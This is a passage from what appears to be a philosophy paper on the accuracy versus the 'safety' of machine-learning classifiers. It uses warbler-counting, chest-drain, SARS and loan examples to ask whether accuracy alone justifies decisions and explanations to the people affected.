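In a stable setting, someone who uses an accurate but unsafe model may lose very little. Suppose an ecologist uses model A to count birds in a place where 99.9 percent of warblers stay on land year after year. The count will be very accurate, and the ecologist does not need to know whether any particular bird is a gull.

The loss is greater when each output affects a different person, because the errors may always fall on the same group of people. A model that relies on chest drains, for example, tends to miss patients who have not yet had treatment. A defender of accuracy can rightly recommend measuring accuracy separately for those patients, but someone first has to realise that drains matter.

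If the setting is unstable, the better model depends on how likely the setting is to change. Suppose half the warblers might move to the water next year. Model A's accuracy would then fall from 99.9 percent to about 75 percent, while model B's would stay at 95 percent. If q is the probability of the move, A's expected accuracy is 0.999 − 0.2495q, which is higher than B's if q is below about 20 percent.

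This calculation uses only accuracy and probability, so it doesn't assume that safety has any value of its own. But nobody would think of doing it without knowing that A uses the background, and A's 99.9 percent accuracy doesn't show that. Using a model can also cause the change. Vandenburgh mentions research on how people alter their behaviour once they know how an algorithm works. For instance, if a lender's classifier favours certain neighbourhoods, applicants may start giving addresses there.

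Safe outputs don't protect a decision-maker against every change either. The SARS detector's outputs could be safe in a hospital with hardly any SARS patients but become unsafe after an outbreak that nobody had reason to expect.

Accuracy alone is not an adequate answer when the person judged can demand a reason. Durán and Jongsma accept this, although they defend black-box algorithms. They think reliability can justify a doctor in believing an output, but the doctor still has to deliberate about what to do. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling, but see this gap between justified belief and justified action as one of the remaining reasons to fear black-box algorithms.

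Suppose a lender refuses someone a loan because of a classifier that uses only the applicant's neighbourhood, and this applicant really would have failed to repay. The applicant can still object that the lender would have refused a neighbour who always pays on time. Vandenburgh thinks people can reasonably object in this way when an algorithm uses the wrong features to decide about them. The lender could reply that the classifier is correct for 99 percent of applicants, but that figure gives no information about what this applicant has done.

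A safe output might not give the person a reason either. If a classifier detected a disease from a faint texture that nobody understood, its outputs could be safe, but the hospital still could not tell a patient what the texture was. The lender, by contrast, could explain its neighbourhood rule in one sentence, even though the rule's correct refusals would be unsafe.
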